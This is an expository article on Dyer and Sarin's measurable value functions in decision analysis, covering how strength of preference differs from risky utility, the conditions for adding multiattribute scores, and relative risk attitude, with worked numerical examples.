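# Dyer and Sarin's measurable value functions: strength of preference and risky utility

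## Strength of preference and utility under risk

A measurable value function assigns numbers to outcomes that are certain, based on a person's preferences. Better outcomes get higher numbers, and the differences between the numbers show how much better they are. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function also assigns numbers to outcomes, but analysts infer it from choices among gambles. The management scientists James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin set out the theory of measurable value functions in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (1979), and over the next three years they worked out how these functions relate to utility functions.

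Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, introduce the problem with an example about oranges. A person prefers more oranges to fewer, at least up to eight. She values three oranges for certain exactly as much as a coin flip that pays eight oranges or none. The flip pays four oranges on average, so she would give up one orange on average to avoid the risk. Economists who follow John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow call such a person risk averse.

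Now suppose Ruth also says that going from no oranges to three is as big an improvement as going from three to eight. Write v for the value she places on oranges, and set v(0) = 0 and v(8) = 1. The two improvements are equal and add up to 1, so v(3) = 0.5. The coin flip has the same value on average, since ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. Her indifference therefore follows from her valuing later oranges less than earlier ones, and a dislike of chance isn't needed to explain it. Dyer and Sarin would instead call her "relatively risk neutral".

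### Two functions on the same outcomes

The weakest scale involved is an ordinal value function, which only ranks sure outcomes. Any increasing transformation of it, such as squaring or taking logarithms of positive values, gives the same ranking.

A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences among lotteries obey certain consistency axioms, then some function u assigns numbers to the outcomes so that ranking lotteries by their average u, weighted by probability, matches the person's own ranking. This average is the lottery's expected utility. For Ruth, setting u(0) = 0 and u(8) = 1 gives the flip an expected utility of 0.5, and since she finds three oranges just as good, u(3) = 0.5. An analyst can work this out without asking her anything about the size of improvements.

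The function v needs that further question. It represents a relation between pairs of outcomes: the improvement from x to w is at least as large as the improvement from z to y if and only if

v(w) − v(x) ≥ v(y) − v(z).

When both improvements start from the same outcome, comparing them is the same as stating an ordinary preference between their end points, so v also ranks outcomes. Dyer and Sarin note that v is unique up to a positive linear transformation, which means that an analyst may replace it only with av + b, where a > 0.

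Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, illustrate this with an example from a textbook by Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards. A new doctor has offers of assistant professorships in five cities and rates only the locations, ignoring salary and prestige. The second column below shows her ratings, and the other columns show two transformations of them.

| City | Rating | Twice the rating, plus 10 | Ten times the square root |
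|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 100 | 210 | 100 |
| Boston | 60 | 130 | 77.5 |
| Los Angeles | 40 | 90 | 63.2 |
| Chicago | 15 | 40 | 38.7 |
| Ann Arbor | 0 | 10 | 0 |

All three columns rank the cities identically. By her own ratings, moving from Boston to San Francisco (40 points) is a bigger improvement than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago (15 points). Doubling the ratings and adding ten changes the gaps to 80 and 30, so the move to San Francisco is still the bigger improvement. Under the square root, the gaps become 22.5 and 38.7, and the order reverses. Any of the columns can be used to determine which job she takes, but only the first two measure how much the location matters to her.

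Since u is also unique up to a positive linear transformation, both functions are interval scales. They can still measure different things, as Celsius temperature and the calendar year do, because uniqueness limits only how the analyst can assign numbers.

Paul, a second orange-eater, gives the same answer as Ruth about the coin flip, so his u(3) is also 0.5, and no answer about the flip could distinguish them. But each orange is worth as much to him as the last, so his v(3) is 3/8, or 0.375. The flip averages 0.5 on v, well above the value of three oranges, yet he treats the two as equal. Something about the gamble itself puts him off.

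### What could "a bigger improvement" mean?

A person like Paul can exist only if statements about the size of an improvement have a meaning that doesn't depend on choices among gambles. Dyer and Sarin review three ways to give them such a meaning.

One approach is to define strength of preference by even-chance lotteries. Take four outcomes in descending order of preference, w, x, y and z, and start from an even chance of x or y. Replacing x by w improves the lottery, and replacing y by z worsens it. If the person welcomes both replacements together, then by definition the step from x up to w outweighs the step from z up to y. This ties strength of preference to choice, but it also makes the value function v and the utility function u the same apart from their zero and unit. The definition therefore rules out a case like Paul's, because his indifference would mean that the step from none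 to three oranges equals the step from three to eight, whatever he said about those steps.

The economist John Harsanyi accepted that result and argued that preferences among lotteries should depend only on how strongly a person feels about the outcomes. Daniel Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn rejected it because the axioms for strength of preference contain no element of risk. Wakker (1994) recounts in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion* that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 textbook likewise listed interpreting u as strength of preference as "Fallacy 3". Von Neumann and Morgenstern had themselves written of utility differences, but added that they used such terms "merely to facilitate the verbal discussion".

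In *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice*, Sarin (1982) identified what a person must accept for the lottery definition to be legitimate. An act here is a plan that yields one outcome on heads and another on tails. Sarin's key assumption is that when two acts yield the same outcome on tails, the strength of preference between them given heads does not depend on what that outcome is. Expected utility theory has a similar rule, but only for *ranking* acts. If two acts yield the same outcome on tails, their ranking depends only on what they yield on heads. A small example shows that this rule is weaker than Sarin's assumption.

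Suppose someone ranks acts by expected utility, with u(0) = 0 and u(8) = 1 for oranges, but her strength of preference for an act is measured by the square of its expected utility. Now suppose her prize if a fair coin lands heads rises from no oranges to eight. If tails pays nothing, her expected utility rises from 0 to 0.5, and its square from 0 to 0.25. If tails pays eight oranges, her expected utility rises from 0.5 to 1, and its square from 0.25 to 1. The same change on heads is three times as large an improvement in the second case. Squaring doesn't change how she ranks acts, so she satisfies the axioms of expected utility but violates Sarin's condition. Harsanyi's position therefore needs a premise about how people feel that the theory of rational choice under risk does not supply.

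Strength of preference can also be measured by willingness to pay. If the person would pay more to exchange x for w than to exchange z for y, the first improvement counts as larger. Smith and Dyer's doctor might find a $100,000 job in Los Angeles as good as a $120,000 job in Ann Arbor, with salaries adjusted for the cost of living. Being in Los Angeles rather than Ann Arbor is then worth $20,000 to her. Dyer and Sarin object that the method uses a second attribute, money, to measure feelings about the first. Their more serious objection is that it works only if money and the other attribute are difference independent, meaning that the size of an improvement in one does not depend on the level of the other.

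Even then, dollar amounts can measure strength of preference only if value also rises linearly with money. Suppose the doctor considers every 20 per cent rise in salary an equal improvement. If Los Angeles is worth $20,000 to her at a salary of $100,000, it is worth $40,000 at $200,000. The dollar amount doubles, although her strength of preference for the city stays the same. Smith and Dyer add the practical difficulty that, in public-sector work, the expert who can judge some attribute may be far removed from the organisation concerned with costs.

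The remaining option is to ask the person to rate outcomes directly, as the doctor did, to order pairs of improvements by size, or to split an interval. To split the interval from none to eight oranges, Ruth names the number that makes the step up from none equal to the step from there to eight. She says three. The analyst gives three oranges a value of 0.5, then splits the intervals from none to three and from three to eight in the same way, and continues until the points trace a curve. This approach takes strength of preference as a primitive, which the person can report but the theory does not define. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, gave axioms for such judgments that do not use probability and proved that the resulting scale is unique up to a linear transformation. Dyer and Sarin concede that no one can verify the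 answers by watching the person choose.

### The ordinalist objection

Most twentieth-century economists rejected the idea of measuring strength of preference. *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007) traces this attitude to Vilfredo Pareto and his successors, who wanted utility to explain purchases, prices and market equilibria. Any increasing transformation of a utility function explains these equally well, so differences in utility add nothing to the explanation. In 1936 Franz Alt showed how to derive a scale with meaningful differences from judgments such as "I prefer $10 to $0 more strongly than $110 to $100", but most economists replied that such judgments rest on introspection and are meaningless. In 1951 Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept anyway". *On the notion of measurable utility* (Caldini,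 2020) reports that Pareto himself accepted that such a scale was possible in theory and doubted only that anyone could measure pleasure precisely.

The economist Mark Machina wrote in 1981 that if he were asked to compare the strength of two preferences, he would "respond to this question by asking what it meant". Smith and Dyer describe the underlying worry that strength-of-preference judgments are "nonoperational", meaning that they match no choice, real or hypothetical. The doctor can choose San Francisco over Boston, but it is much less clear what she would be choosing if she chose the move from Boston to San Francisco over the move from Ann Arbor to Chicago, since she can't start out in both places. Wakker regards doubts about whether v can be observed as the most fundamental reason why the distinction between value and utility lost favour.

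Some critics accept the question but doubt that people's answers have the structure of a numerical scale. Gerasimou (2019), in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, points out that a unique v fixes ratios of differences. The doctor's ratings therefore imply that moving from Boston to San Francisco is 2.67 times the improvement of moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago, which is more precise than a feeling seems to support. Paul Samuelson had objected in 1938 to a related requirement, that improvements add up. Take four outcomes a, b, c and d, from best to worst. If the step from b to a is larger than the step from d to c, then v(a) − v(b) > v(c) − v(d). Adding v(b) − v(c) to both sides gives v(a) − v(c) > v(b) − v(d), so the step from c to a must be larger than the step from d to b. Samuelson saw no reason why a person's judgments should obey this arithmetic, and Gerasimou constructs orderings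 that seem sensible but violate it, so that no measurable value function can represent them.

### Replies

Dyer replies to Machina that, in practice, he has found people quite willing to compare improvements, including ones that have nothing to do with money. This is weak evidence on its own, because people will answer many questions that have no good answer.

He has a better argument against those who say that decision analysts don't need the concept, which is that analysts rely on it constantly, often without noticing. Smith and Dyer cite a model with 134 attributes that Gregory Parnell and colleagues built for the US Air Force in the 1990s. Project teams first agreed whether the value curve for each attribute was straight, concave, convex or s-shaped. An increasing transformation can turn a straight line into a curve, so agreeing on a shape is meaningful only if the sizes of improvements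 are meaningful. Common practice therefore presupposes strength of preference, although a committed ordinalist could still reply that the practice is at fault.

Dyer and Sarin agree that u is enough if the aim is only to rank lotteries. They want v to understand the ranking and tell whether a cautious choice comes from Ruth's sort of reason or Paul's.

Farquhar and Keller (1989), in *Preference intensity measurement*, also try to link strength of preference to choice. They attribute much of the sixty-year dispute to poor measurement procedures. They want a procedure whose results an analyst can check against actual choices among naturally occurring options, that fits the decision problem as it stands, and that keeps extraneous factors out of the measurement. Their most promising candidate uses identical copies of an attribute. Suppose a health planner sets waiting times at two identical clinics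 and cares about each in the same way, whatever happens at the other. The value of a plan is then the sum of v for the two clinics. If she prefers w at one clinic and z at the other to x and y, then v(w) + v(z) > v(x) + v(y), and so v(w) − v(x) > v(y) − v(z). Her choice between two sure plans therefore orders two differences in value, with the two clinics replacing the heads and tails of the lottery definition. The method still assumes independence, which a planner who dislikes treating the two clinics unequally would violate.

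Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, attribute to the philosopher Patrick Suppes the view that utility can represent preference differences and still have an empirical connection with choices. Gerasimou lists observations that might supply the connection, including how often a person picks one option over another, how quickly, and with how much effort. Frequency alone would make some unequal improvements look equal, since nearly everyone will always take $5 over nothing and $5,000 over nothing. Abdellaoui and colleagues measured utility in the same people from both judged strength of preference and risky choices, and found that the two agreed well once they corrected for the way people weight probabilities.

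## Conditions for combining several attributes

The doctor who rated five cities left salary and prestige aside. To choose between actual offers she has to bring all three attributes together. The usual method is to score each attribute separately, multiply each score by a weight, and add the results:

v(x₁, …, xₙ) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ).

Here xᵢ is the level of attribute i, vᵢ runs from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, and the weights λᵢ add up to 1. She can add the weighted values only if her preferences meet certain conditions, which are stricter if the total has to measure strength of preference as well as rank the offers.

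### Additive functions that rank outcomes

An additive ranking requires mutual preferential independence, which means that trade-offs among any set of attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. If the doctor is indifferent between $100,000 in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor when both jobs carry high prestige, she must also be indifferent when both carry low prestige. Her trade-offs between salary and prestige must be the same in every city. The economist Gérard Debreu proved that, given some technical assumptions such as continuity, an additive function can rank outcomes with three or more attributes if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent.

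With only two attributes there is no third one to hold fixed, so the condition is not enough. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, illustrates the extra requirement with the size and price of a house. Suppose a buyer finds that growing from 500 to 600 square feet exactly makes up for a price rise from £120,000 to £130,000, and also for a rise from £180,000 to £186,000. If growing from 600 to 720 square feet makes up for the first rise, it must also make up for the second. Mathematicians call this the Reidemeister condition. Morton describes a buyer who would violate it. In a cheap house he would use extra space for parties, but after paying for an expensive one he would have no money for parties and only more to clean.

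All of these conditions concern choices between sure outcomes, so they cannot determine how large an improvement is. Bouyssou and Pirlot note in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* that taking the exponential of an additive ranking function gives a function that multiplies where the original adds. Suppose a good city and a good salary each contribute one point to the additive total, which is then 0, 1 or 2. The exponentials are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, which rank the offers identically, so the doctor's choices fit both versions equally well. But a good city always adds one point in the additive version, while in the exponential version it adds 1.7 points with a bad salary and 4.7 with a good one.

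The additive function in Debreu's theorem is unique up to a positive linear transformation, just as a measurable value function is, so the difference between them is easy to overlook. The additive function's uniqueness comes from considering only additive functions, not from anything the doctor has said about the size of improvements.

### When the differences measure strength of preference

In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, Dyer and Sarin closed the gap with two further conditions. Difference consistency, which few people would dispute, links strength of preference to ordinary preference. If a person prefers x to y and y to z, then going from z to x must be a bigger improvement than going from z to y.

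Difference independence is much more restrictive. Location is difference independent of salary and prestige if moving from Ann Arbor to Los Angeles is an equally large improvement at every salary and level of prestige. If the attributes are mutually preferentially independent and difference consistent, and at least one is difference independent of the others, the additive function that ranks outcomes is also a measurable value function.

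One difference independent attribute is enough, because the others must then be difference independent too. Let V be the additive ranking function. Because of difference consistency, the measurable function v ranks outcomes in the same way as V, so v must be some increasing function f of V. Suppose salary is the difference independent attribute, and some rise in salary adds 1 to V. If V was t before the rise, v goes up by f(t + 1) − f(t), and this amount must be the same whatever the other attributes contribute to t. Squaring, for example, doesn't work, since the increase is 1 when t = 0 and 3 when t = 1. This condition must hold for salary rises of every size, and only a straight line satisfies it. So v is V with a different zero and unit, which makes all the other attributes difference independent.

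### When the size of an improvement varies

Difference independence often fails. Engel and Wellman (2014), in *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence*, describe a company buying hard drives. A long warranty is worth more to the company on a low-quality drive than on a high-quality one. But at every level of quality, the company may find that going from one year of warranty to two is a bigger improvement than going from two years to three. Warranty is then weakly difference independent of quality, because quality changes the sizes of the warranty improvements but not their ranking.

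Under weak difference independence, the level of quality can shift or stretch the value curve for warranty but cannot bend it. Dyer and Sarin showed that this condition, combined with mutual preferential independence, gives a measurable value function that is either additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative form is

1 + λv = (1 + λλ₁v₁)(1 + λλ₂v₂)…(1 + λλₙvₙ),

or 1 + λv = ∏(1 + λλᵢvᵢ) for short. The weights λᵢ no longer have to add up to 1. The constant λ, which is greater than −1 and not zero, measures how the attributes interact. To find it, set every vᵢ to 1, so that v is also 1, and solve 1 + λ = ∏(1 + λλᵢ).

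If two attributes are each weakly difference independent of the other and λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.4, the multiplicative form expands to v = 0.4v₁ + 0.4v₂ + 0.16λv₁v₂. At the best levels, v, v₁ and v₂ all equal 1, so 1 = 0.8 + 0.16λ. This gives λ = 1.25 and makes the last term 0.2v₁v₂. The table shows the resulting values of v.

| First attribute | Second attribute at its worst | Second attribute at its best |
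|---|---|---|
| Worst (v₁ = 0) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Halfway (v₁ = 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Best (v₁ = 1) | 0.4 | 1 |

A full improvement on the first attribute is worth 0.4 when the second attribute is at its worst and 0.6 when the second is at its best. In both columns, the halfway level splits the improvement into two equal parts, worth 0.2 each in the left column and 0.3 each in the right.

If λ is positive, the attributes are complements, and each is worth more when the other is good. If both weights were 0.6, λ would be about −0.56 and the attributes would be substitutes. A full improvement on one attribute would then be worth 0.6 when the other was bad and only 0.4 when it was good. If both weights were 0.5, there would be no interaction and the function would be additive.

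Some preferences fit neither form. Fleisher (1985), in *A New Measure of Attitude Towards Risk*, gives the example of a farmer whose liking for rain depends on the amount of sunshine. If the farmer prefers more rain in a sunny season but less in a dull one, even the ranking of rain levels reverses, so both preferential independence and weak difference independence fail.

### The matching conditions for lotteries

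Decision analysts already had similar conditions for the utility function u, which they infer from choices among lotteries.

| Form of the function | Condition for v, under certainty | Condition for u, under risk |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Difference independence: the size of an improvement on one attribute does not depend on the others | Additive independence: the ranking of lotteries depends only on the probabilities for each attribute taken separately |
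| Additive or multiplicative | Weak difference independence: the ranking of improvements on one attribute does not depend on the others | Utility independence: the ranking of lotteries over one attribute does not depend on the fixed levels of the others |

Fleisher illustrates additive independence with two lotteries. In the first, a fair coin decides whether both attributes are good or both are bad. In the second, the coin decides which attribute is good, and the other is bad. Each attribute has an even chance of being good in both lotteries, so under additive independence a person must be indifferent between them. Fleisher gives the example of a farm manager who is considering a high-yielding grain that is sensitive to pests, along with a new system of pest control. Neither is much use to him if the other fails, so he prefers the first lottery, in which the two succeed or fail together,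 and his preferences violate additive independence. If his utility function were multiplicative with the weights of 0.4 used above, the first lottery would have an expected utility of 0.5 and the second 0.4.

The conditions for the value function v and the utility function u are similar, but neither set implies the other. Two attributes might be difference independent for a person who still prefers the lottery that guarantees a good level of one of them, because it rules out the worst outcome. Her v is then additive, but her u is not. Her relative risk attitude describes how u curves relative to v.

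Dyer and Sarin also made a technical error because of this resemblance. In 1979 they generalised the theorem about additive and multiplicative utility functions to measurable value functions by relying on how tightly preferences fix the scale of v. In *On the Difference Between the Cardinalities of Measurable Value Functions*, Deichtmann and Sainfort (1997) pointed out that u and v differ in this respect, and supplied the additional technical condition that the theorem requires for v.

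### A worked example: quality and length of life

Smith and Dyer use an example from health to show how an analyst can go wrong when mutual preferential independence holds but difference independence fails. Let q be a person's quality of life, from 0.2 to 1, where 1 is perfect health. Let l be the number of years she lives in that state, from 0 to 50, and c her yearly consumption. Her measurable value function, which the analyst doesn't know, is

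v = q × √l × u(c),

where u(c) is some positive function that rises with consumption. (It is not a utility function for lotteries.) Taking logarithms gives ln q + ½ ln l + ln u(c), which ranks lives in the same way as v whenever l is above zero. An additive ranking function therefore exists. But better health is worth more to her in a longer life. With u(c) set to 1, going from q = 0.5 to q = 1 adds 1 to v if she lives four years and 3 if she lives 36.

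The analyst now has to find the curve for quality. The standard technique is midvalue splitting, the method used for Ruth's curve for oranges. If he asks her for the level halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, and she compares the two improvements directly, she says 0.6 because v is linear in q.

For an additive ranking function, however, the midvalue has a different definition. It is the level m for which she would give up the same amount of some *other* attribute to go from 0.2 to m as to go from m to 1. Let that attribute be years of life, starting from 50, and let d be the number of years she gives up. She must then be indifferent between quality 0.2 for 50 years and quality m for 50 − d years, and also between quality m for 50 years and quality 1 for 50 − d years. In terms of v, with consumption held constant,

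0.2√50 = m√(50 − d) and m√50 = √(50 − d).

Dividing one equation by the other gives 0.2/m = m, so m = √0.2, or about 0.447. Substituting this back gives d = 40, so she would give up 40 of her 50 years to go from 0.2 to 0.447. Another person with the same preferences who starts at 0.447 would also give up 40 of 50 years to reach perfect health. If the questions start from 45 years instead, d falls to 36, but the midvalue is still 0.447.

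Both sets of answers are correct. Her trade-off answers give a logarithmic curve for each attribute, and adding these curves ranks lives correctly. Her direct answers give a straight line for quality and a square root curve for years, which describe her strength of preference on each attribute when the others are held fixed. Adding the curves from the direct answers is a mistake.

This can reverse a ranking, as the following example shows, using numbers invented for this report rather than Smith and Dyer's. If consumption is fixed with u(c) = 1, and quality and years are given equal weights, the additive model is 0.5 × (q − 0.2)/0.8 + 0.5 × √(l/50).

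| Life | True value, q√l | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect health (q = 1) for 8 years | 2.83 | 0.70 |
| Half quality (q = 0.5) for 40 years | 3.16 | 0.63 |

She prefers the longer life, but the model scores the shorter one higher. Reducing the weight on quality below about 0.44 would correct this pair, but no choice of weights ranks every pair correctly, because the model adds length and quality of life, whereas she multiplies them. The model gives zero years in perfect health a score of 0.5. Morton makes the same objection: a life extension of no duration has no value, however good the health. This is why health economists multiply the two when they calculate quality-adjusted life years.

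### What analysts assume in practice

Smith and Dyer's article came from a disagreement between them about the Air Force model with 134 attributes, which its builders used to evaluate 43 concepts for air and space systems. Dyer had described the model's value function as measurable. Smith objected that the builders had never mentioned measurability, only "standard decision analysis techniques", and that mutual preferential independence was enough to justify adding the attributes' values.

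Dyer agreed that it was enough for an additive function to exist, but his point was about how analysts find the curves. The trade-off version of midvalue splitting requires a person to make two indifference judgments at once, and almost nobody uses it. Smith and Dyer know of only one application, and even there it isn't clear that the people questioned thought about the other attribute. Analysts instead ask for direct ratings or midpoints, which can be used in an additive model only if the model is measurable.

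The health example also shows why the Air Force teams were assuming measurability when they described curves as straight or concave. The curve for quality is a straight line if it shows strength of preference, but logarithmic if it belongs to the additive ranking function.

Textbooks can obscure the assumption. Morton says that scores should show how intensely a person prefers one option to another, and his explanation of how to find midpoints doesn't mention any other attribute. But he names preferential independence as the critical condition for scoring and weighting. He suggests testing it by asking whether a person can assess performance on one criterion without knowing the level of another, which is closer to a test of difference independence.

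Smith then proposed avoiding strength of preference by pricing out, which converts every attribute into money. Suppose the doctor has an offer of $100,000 in Los Angeles with a B for prestige, and takes Ann Arbor with an F as her base case. If being in Los Angeles rather than Ann Arbor is worth $20,000 to her, and she would want another $15,000 to accept an F instead of a B, the offer is as good as $135,000 in the base case. She can convert every offer this way and choose the one with the highest figure. The procedure assumes nothing about the form of her preferences except that she wants more money, but she has to answer a great many questions if there are many offers.

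Analysts usually shorten the work with two assumptions. The first, mutual preferential independence, means that the price of a city doesn't depend on prestige, though it may still depend on salary. The second is that neither the price of a city nor the price of prestige depends on salary. The doctor then prices each city and each grade of prestige only once, and the value of an offer is its salary plus the two prices. Smith pointed out that this gives each curve a concrete meaning in dollars.

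Dyer replied that Smith had reintroduced the measurability conditions, because assuming that prices do not depend on salary is in effect assuming difference independence, and difference consistency holds by construction. Smith accepted this but still liked the concreteness of dollar amounts, which a person can test against trades she would actually make.

Engel and Wellman make the same connection in their work on auctions in which suppliers compete on price, quality, delivery and other terms. They treat a buyer's willingness to pay as a measurable value function. Earlier auction designs that added up amounts for each attribute therefore assumed that what a buyer would pay for a longer warranty on a drive did not depend on the drive's quality.

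Smith and Dyer end with two questions for an analyst to ask before adding scores:

- Do trade-offs between two attributes depend on the levels of the others?
- Does the size of an improvement on one attribute depend on the levels of the others?

The analyst can add direct ratings only if the answer to both questions is no. The person in the health example would answer no to the question about trade-offs and yes to the one about improvements, so an analyst who asked only about trade-offs would not notice that her ratings can't be added. Weak difference independence holds in her case, and a multiplicative function would represent her preferences correctly.

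Redefining the attributes is sometimes simpler. Morton's house buyer cares less about a nearby swimming pool if there is already a park, because she wants either one for exercise. Replacing both with a single attribute, facilities for exercise, removes the interaction.

When only some attributes interact, Engel and Wellman group those that do and add together a value function for each group. In one example, a product has three optional features. The first adds 5 points to the buyer's value without the second and 4 points with it, whether or not the third is present. The second and third also interact. The buyer's value is the sum of one function of the first and second features and another of the second and third. In most of their simulated auctions, this kind of model produced significantly more total gain for buyers and sellers than an additive approximation of the same preferences.

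## Relative risk attitude

An analyst who has measured both v and u on the same outcomes can compare how sharply the two curves bend. Dyer and Sarin define a person's relative risk attitude by this comparison, using Pratt's measure of curvature.

### How much each curve bends

Pratt's measure of risk aversion is

r(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x),

where u′ is the slope of the utility function at x and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing by the slope makes r independent of the arbitrary unit of u. If r is positive, u flattens as x rises, and the person would rather have the average of a small gamble than the gamble itself. Pratt showed that she would pay about r/2 times the variance to escape a small gamble whose average gain is zero.

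Dyer and Sarin apply the same formula to the measurable value function:

m(x) = −v″(x)/v′(x).

Dyer and Sarin call m the coefficient of value satiation and define it without using gambles. It is positive if each extra unit is a smaller improvement than the one before, and zero if all units are equally large improvements.

Because v and u both rise with x, the analyst can write utility as a function of value, u(x) = u_v(v(x)). The chain rule then gives

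u′ = u_v′·v′ and u″ = u_v″·(v′)² + u_v′·v″.

Dividing the second equation by the first and changing the signs gives

r − m = v′·r_v, where r_v = −u_v″/u_v′.

r_v is Pratt's measure applied to gambles over value instead of gambles over dollars or oranges. The slope v′ converts it back into the units of x. Since v′ is positive, r_v has the same sign as r − m. A person is therefore relatively risk averse where r is greater than m, relatively risk neutral where the two are equal, and relatively risk prone where r is smaller.

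The name causes confusion, because economists already used "relative risk aversion" for x times r. Fleisher adopts the word "intrinsic" to avoid it.

An analyst can find out which case applies without calculating derivatives. She offers a person an even chance of two outcomes and asks for his certainty equivalent and his equal difference point, whose value is the average of the two prizes' values. If he prefers the equal difference point to the lottery, something other than diminishing value is making the lottery unattractive, so he is relatively risk averse over that interval; if he prefers the lottery, he is relatively risk prone. For the coin flip over oranges, Ruth gives three as both points, while Paul's equal difference point is four and his certainty equivalent is three.

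### Splitting a risk premium in two

Suppose a woman's value function for x thousand dollars is v = √x, and her utility function is u = 1 − exp(−0.2√x). She faces a gamble with an equal chance of receiving nothing or $100,000.

The lottery pays 50 on average. Its prizes have values of 0 and 10, so the equal difference point has a value of 5, which corresponds to x = 25. The prizes have utilities of 0 and 0.865, so the expected utility is 0.432. Solving 1 − exp(−0.2√x) = 0.432 gives √x = 2.83, so the certainty equivalent is about 8.

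Her risk premium is therefore 50 − 8 = 42. Diminishing value accounts for the 25 points between the average and the equal difference point. Dyer and Sarin call the remaining 17 points the relative risk premium. The table compares her with three other people who have the same value function but different utility functions.

| Utility function | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium | Part due to diminishing value | Part due to relative risk attitude |
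|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − exp(−0.2√x) | 8 | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| √x | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| x^0.75 | 40 | 10 | 25 | −15 |
| x | 50 | 0 | 25 | −25 |

The man in the last row judges lotteries by their average winnings, so he is risk neutral by Pratt's measure. But he is indifferent between the lottery and a sure 50, which has a value of 7.07, although the lottery's average value is only 5. He is willing to give up about two units of value for the gamble, so he is relatively risk prone. The person with u = x^0.75 is risk averse by Pratt's measure but also relatively risk prone.

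The proportions also vary with the stakes. If the woman in the first row already has 100 and faces an even chance of winning or losing 10, her risk premium is 0.75. Only 0.25 of this comes from diminishing value, because √x is nearly straight between 90 and 110.

The split is only as accurate as her estimate of the equal difference point. If she had put it at 30 instead of 25, five points would have been attributed to risk attitude instead of diminishing value, even though her choices among lotteries would be the same.

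### Should the attitude be constant?

In a 1979 manuscript, David Bell and Howard Raiffa argued that a rational person's r_v should be the same at every level of value. As Fleisher recounts, they first rescaled money and the other attribute by strength of preference, so that equal steps on the new scale were equal improvements. Diminishing value then does not affect lotteries over the rescaled outcomes. They expected a single number to describe what remained, the person's basic psychological attitude to risk.

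One assumption that would justify a single number is that adding the same amount of value to every prize in two lotteries never changes which lottery she prefers. In that case r_v cannot depend on where the prizes lie on the value scale. If it equals a constant ρ, solving −u_v″/u_v′ = ρ gives, apart from the zero and unit of u,

- u = −exp(−ρv) if ρ is positive,
- u = v if ρ is zero,
- u = exp(−ρv) if ρ is negative.

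The woman in the example fits the first form, with ρ = 0.2. The man with u = x fits none of the forms, because his utility is the square of his value.

The axioms behind u and v don't require relative risk attitude to be constant, and it seems reasonable enough for someone to mind a gamble over value less when she is already well off. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, derive the constant form from more explicit premises. They imagine a second good, a "yardstick", that a person can trade against money. Under certainty, she ranks combinations of x dollars and y units of the yardstick by f(x) + y. They also assume that her ranking of lotteries over money doesn't depend on how much of the yardstick she has. Since extra units raise f(x) + y by the same amount for every prize without changing that ranking, u must be a linear or exponential function of f.

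Alaoui and Penta's f plays the role of v, but it comes from trade-offs rather than judgments about the size of improvements. Their formula for r is Dyer and Sarin's with r_v held constant. Their argument depends on assumptions about the yardstick, and they allow that attitudes to pure risk might depend on a reference level of it, which would require a weaker assumption. Smidts (1997), in *The relationship between risk attitude and strength of preference*, found that an exponential relation fitted data from 253 farmers better than a linear one.

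Dyer and Sarin conclude that r_v cannot be constant if r and m are both constant, nonzero and unequal, as they are when the value and utility functions are exponential with different coefficients. Suppose m is 0.01 and r is 0.03 at every level of x. Then r − m is always 0.02, and it must equal v′·r_v. When x rises by 100 units, v′ falls to 37 per cent of its starting level, so r_v must rise to 2.7 times its starting level. If m is zero, v′ is constant, so r_v and r can both be constant.

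If r_v and m are instead positive constants, then r = m + v′·r_v falls as x rises. Dyer and Sarin suggest this may help explain why economists find it natural to describe people as becoming less risk averse as they get richer.

Studies of managers had often found s-shaped utility functions, with risk aversion for gains and risk seeking for losses. Dyer and Sarin also proposed testing whether the value function is s-shaped and the relative risk attitude is constant throughout. If so, the s-shape in utility would reflect how much gains and losses matter to the managers, rather than a switch in their relative risk attitude at the status quo.

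### Applying one attitude to several attributes

Decision analysts sometimes get the utility function for each attribute from a different expert. For a dam, a biologist might supply the one for fish stocks and an engineer the one for flood control. Each function includes the expert's own attitude to risk, so the combined utility function could be more risk averse about fish than about floods only because the biologist is more cautious than the engineer. Dyer and Sarin would ask the experts only for value functions. The analyst would then convert these into utility functions with one relative risk attitude, taken from the decision maker or from a consensus of the experts.

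This requires the decision maker to accept the experts' judgments about the size of improvements, and to have the same relative risk attitude on every attribute. Dyer and Sarin conjectured that the second condition holds, but only for a person acting in one role. They thought someone might well have one attitude as a company manager and another when investing her own money.

The same conjecture would help a single person who finds some lottery questions easier than others. A car buyer may know what sure price is as good as a gamble between two prices, but not know how to answer a similar question about a car's appearance. The analyst can measure both u and v for cost, work out r_v, and apply it to the buyer's value function for appearance.

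The analyst must first put the two attributes on a common scale. Suppose the decision maker's overall value is 0.8 times her value for cost plus 0.2 times her value for appearance, each running from 0 to 1. Her answers about cost fit the exponential form with ρ = 1.6. Per unit of overall value this is 1.6/0.8 = 2, so ρ for appearance is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Her certainty equivalent for an even chance of the worst or the best appearance then has an appearance value of 0.45. Using 1.6 for appearance as well would give 0.32 and make her look far too cautious about appearance.

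The calculation also assumes that cost and appearance are difference independent. Alaoui and Penta make the equivalent assumption, that value under certainty is a sum of separate functions, when they apply a risk attitude from one domain to another. Their example is a wealthy Formula 1 driver who insures his property and diversifies his investments but takes great risks on the track. If each extra dollar is worth the same to him, his caution with money shows an aversion to pure risk. His driving is consistent with the same aversion if each further gain in racing success is worth much more to him than the last.

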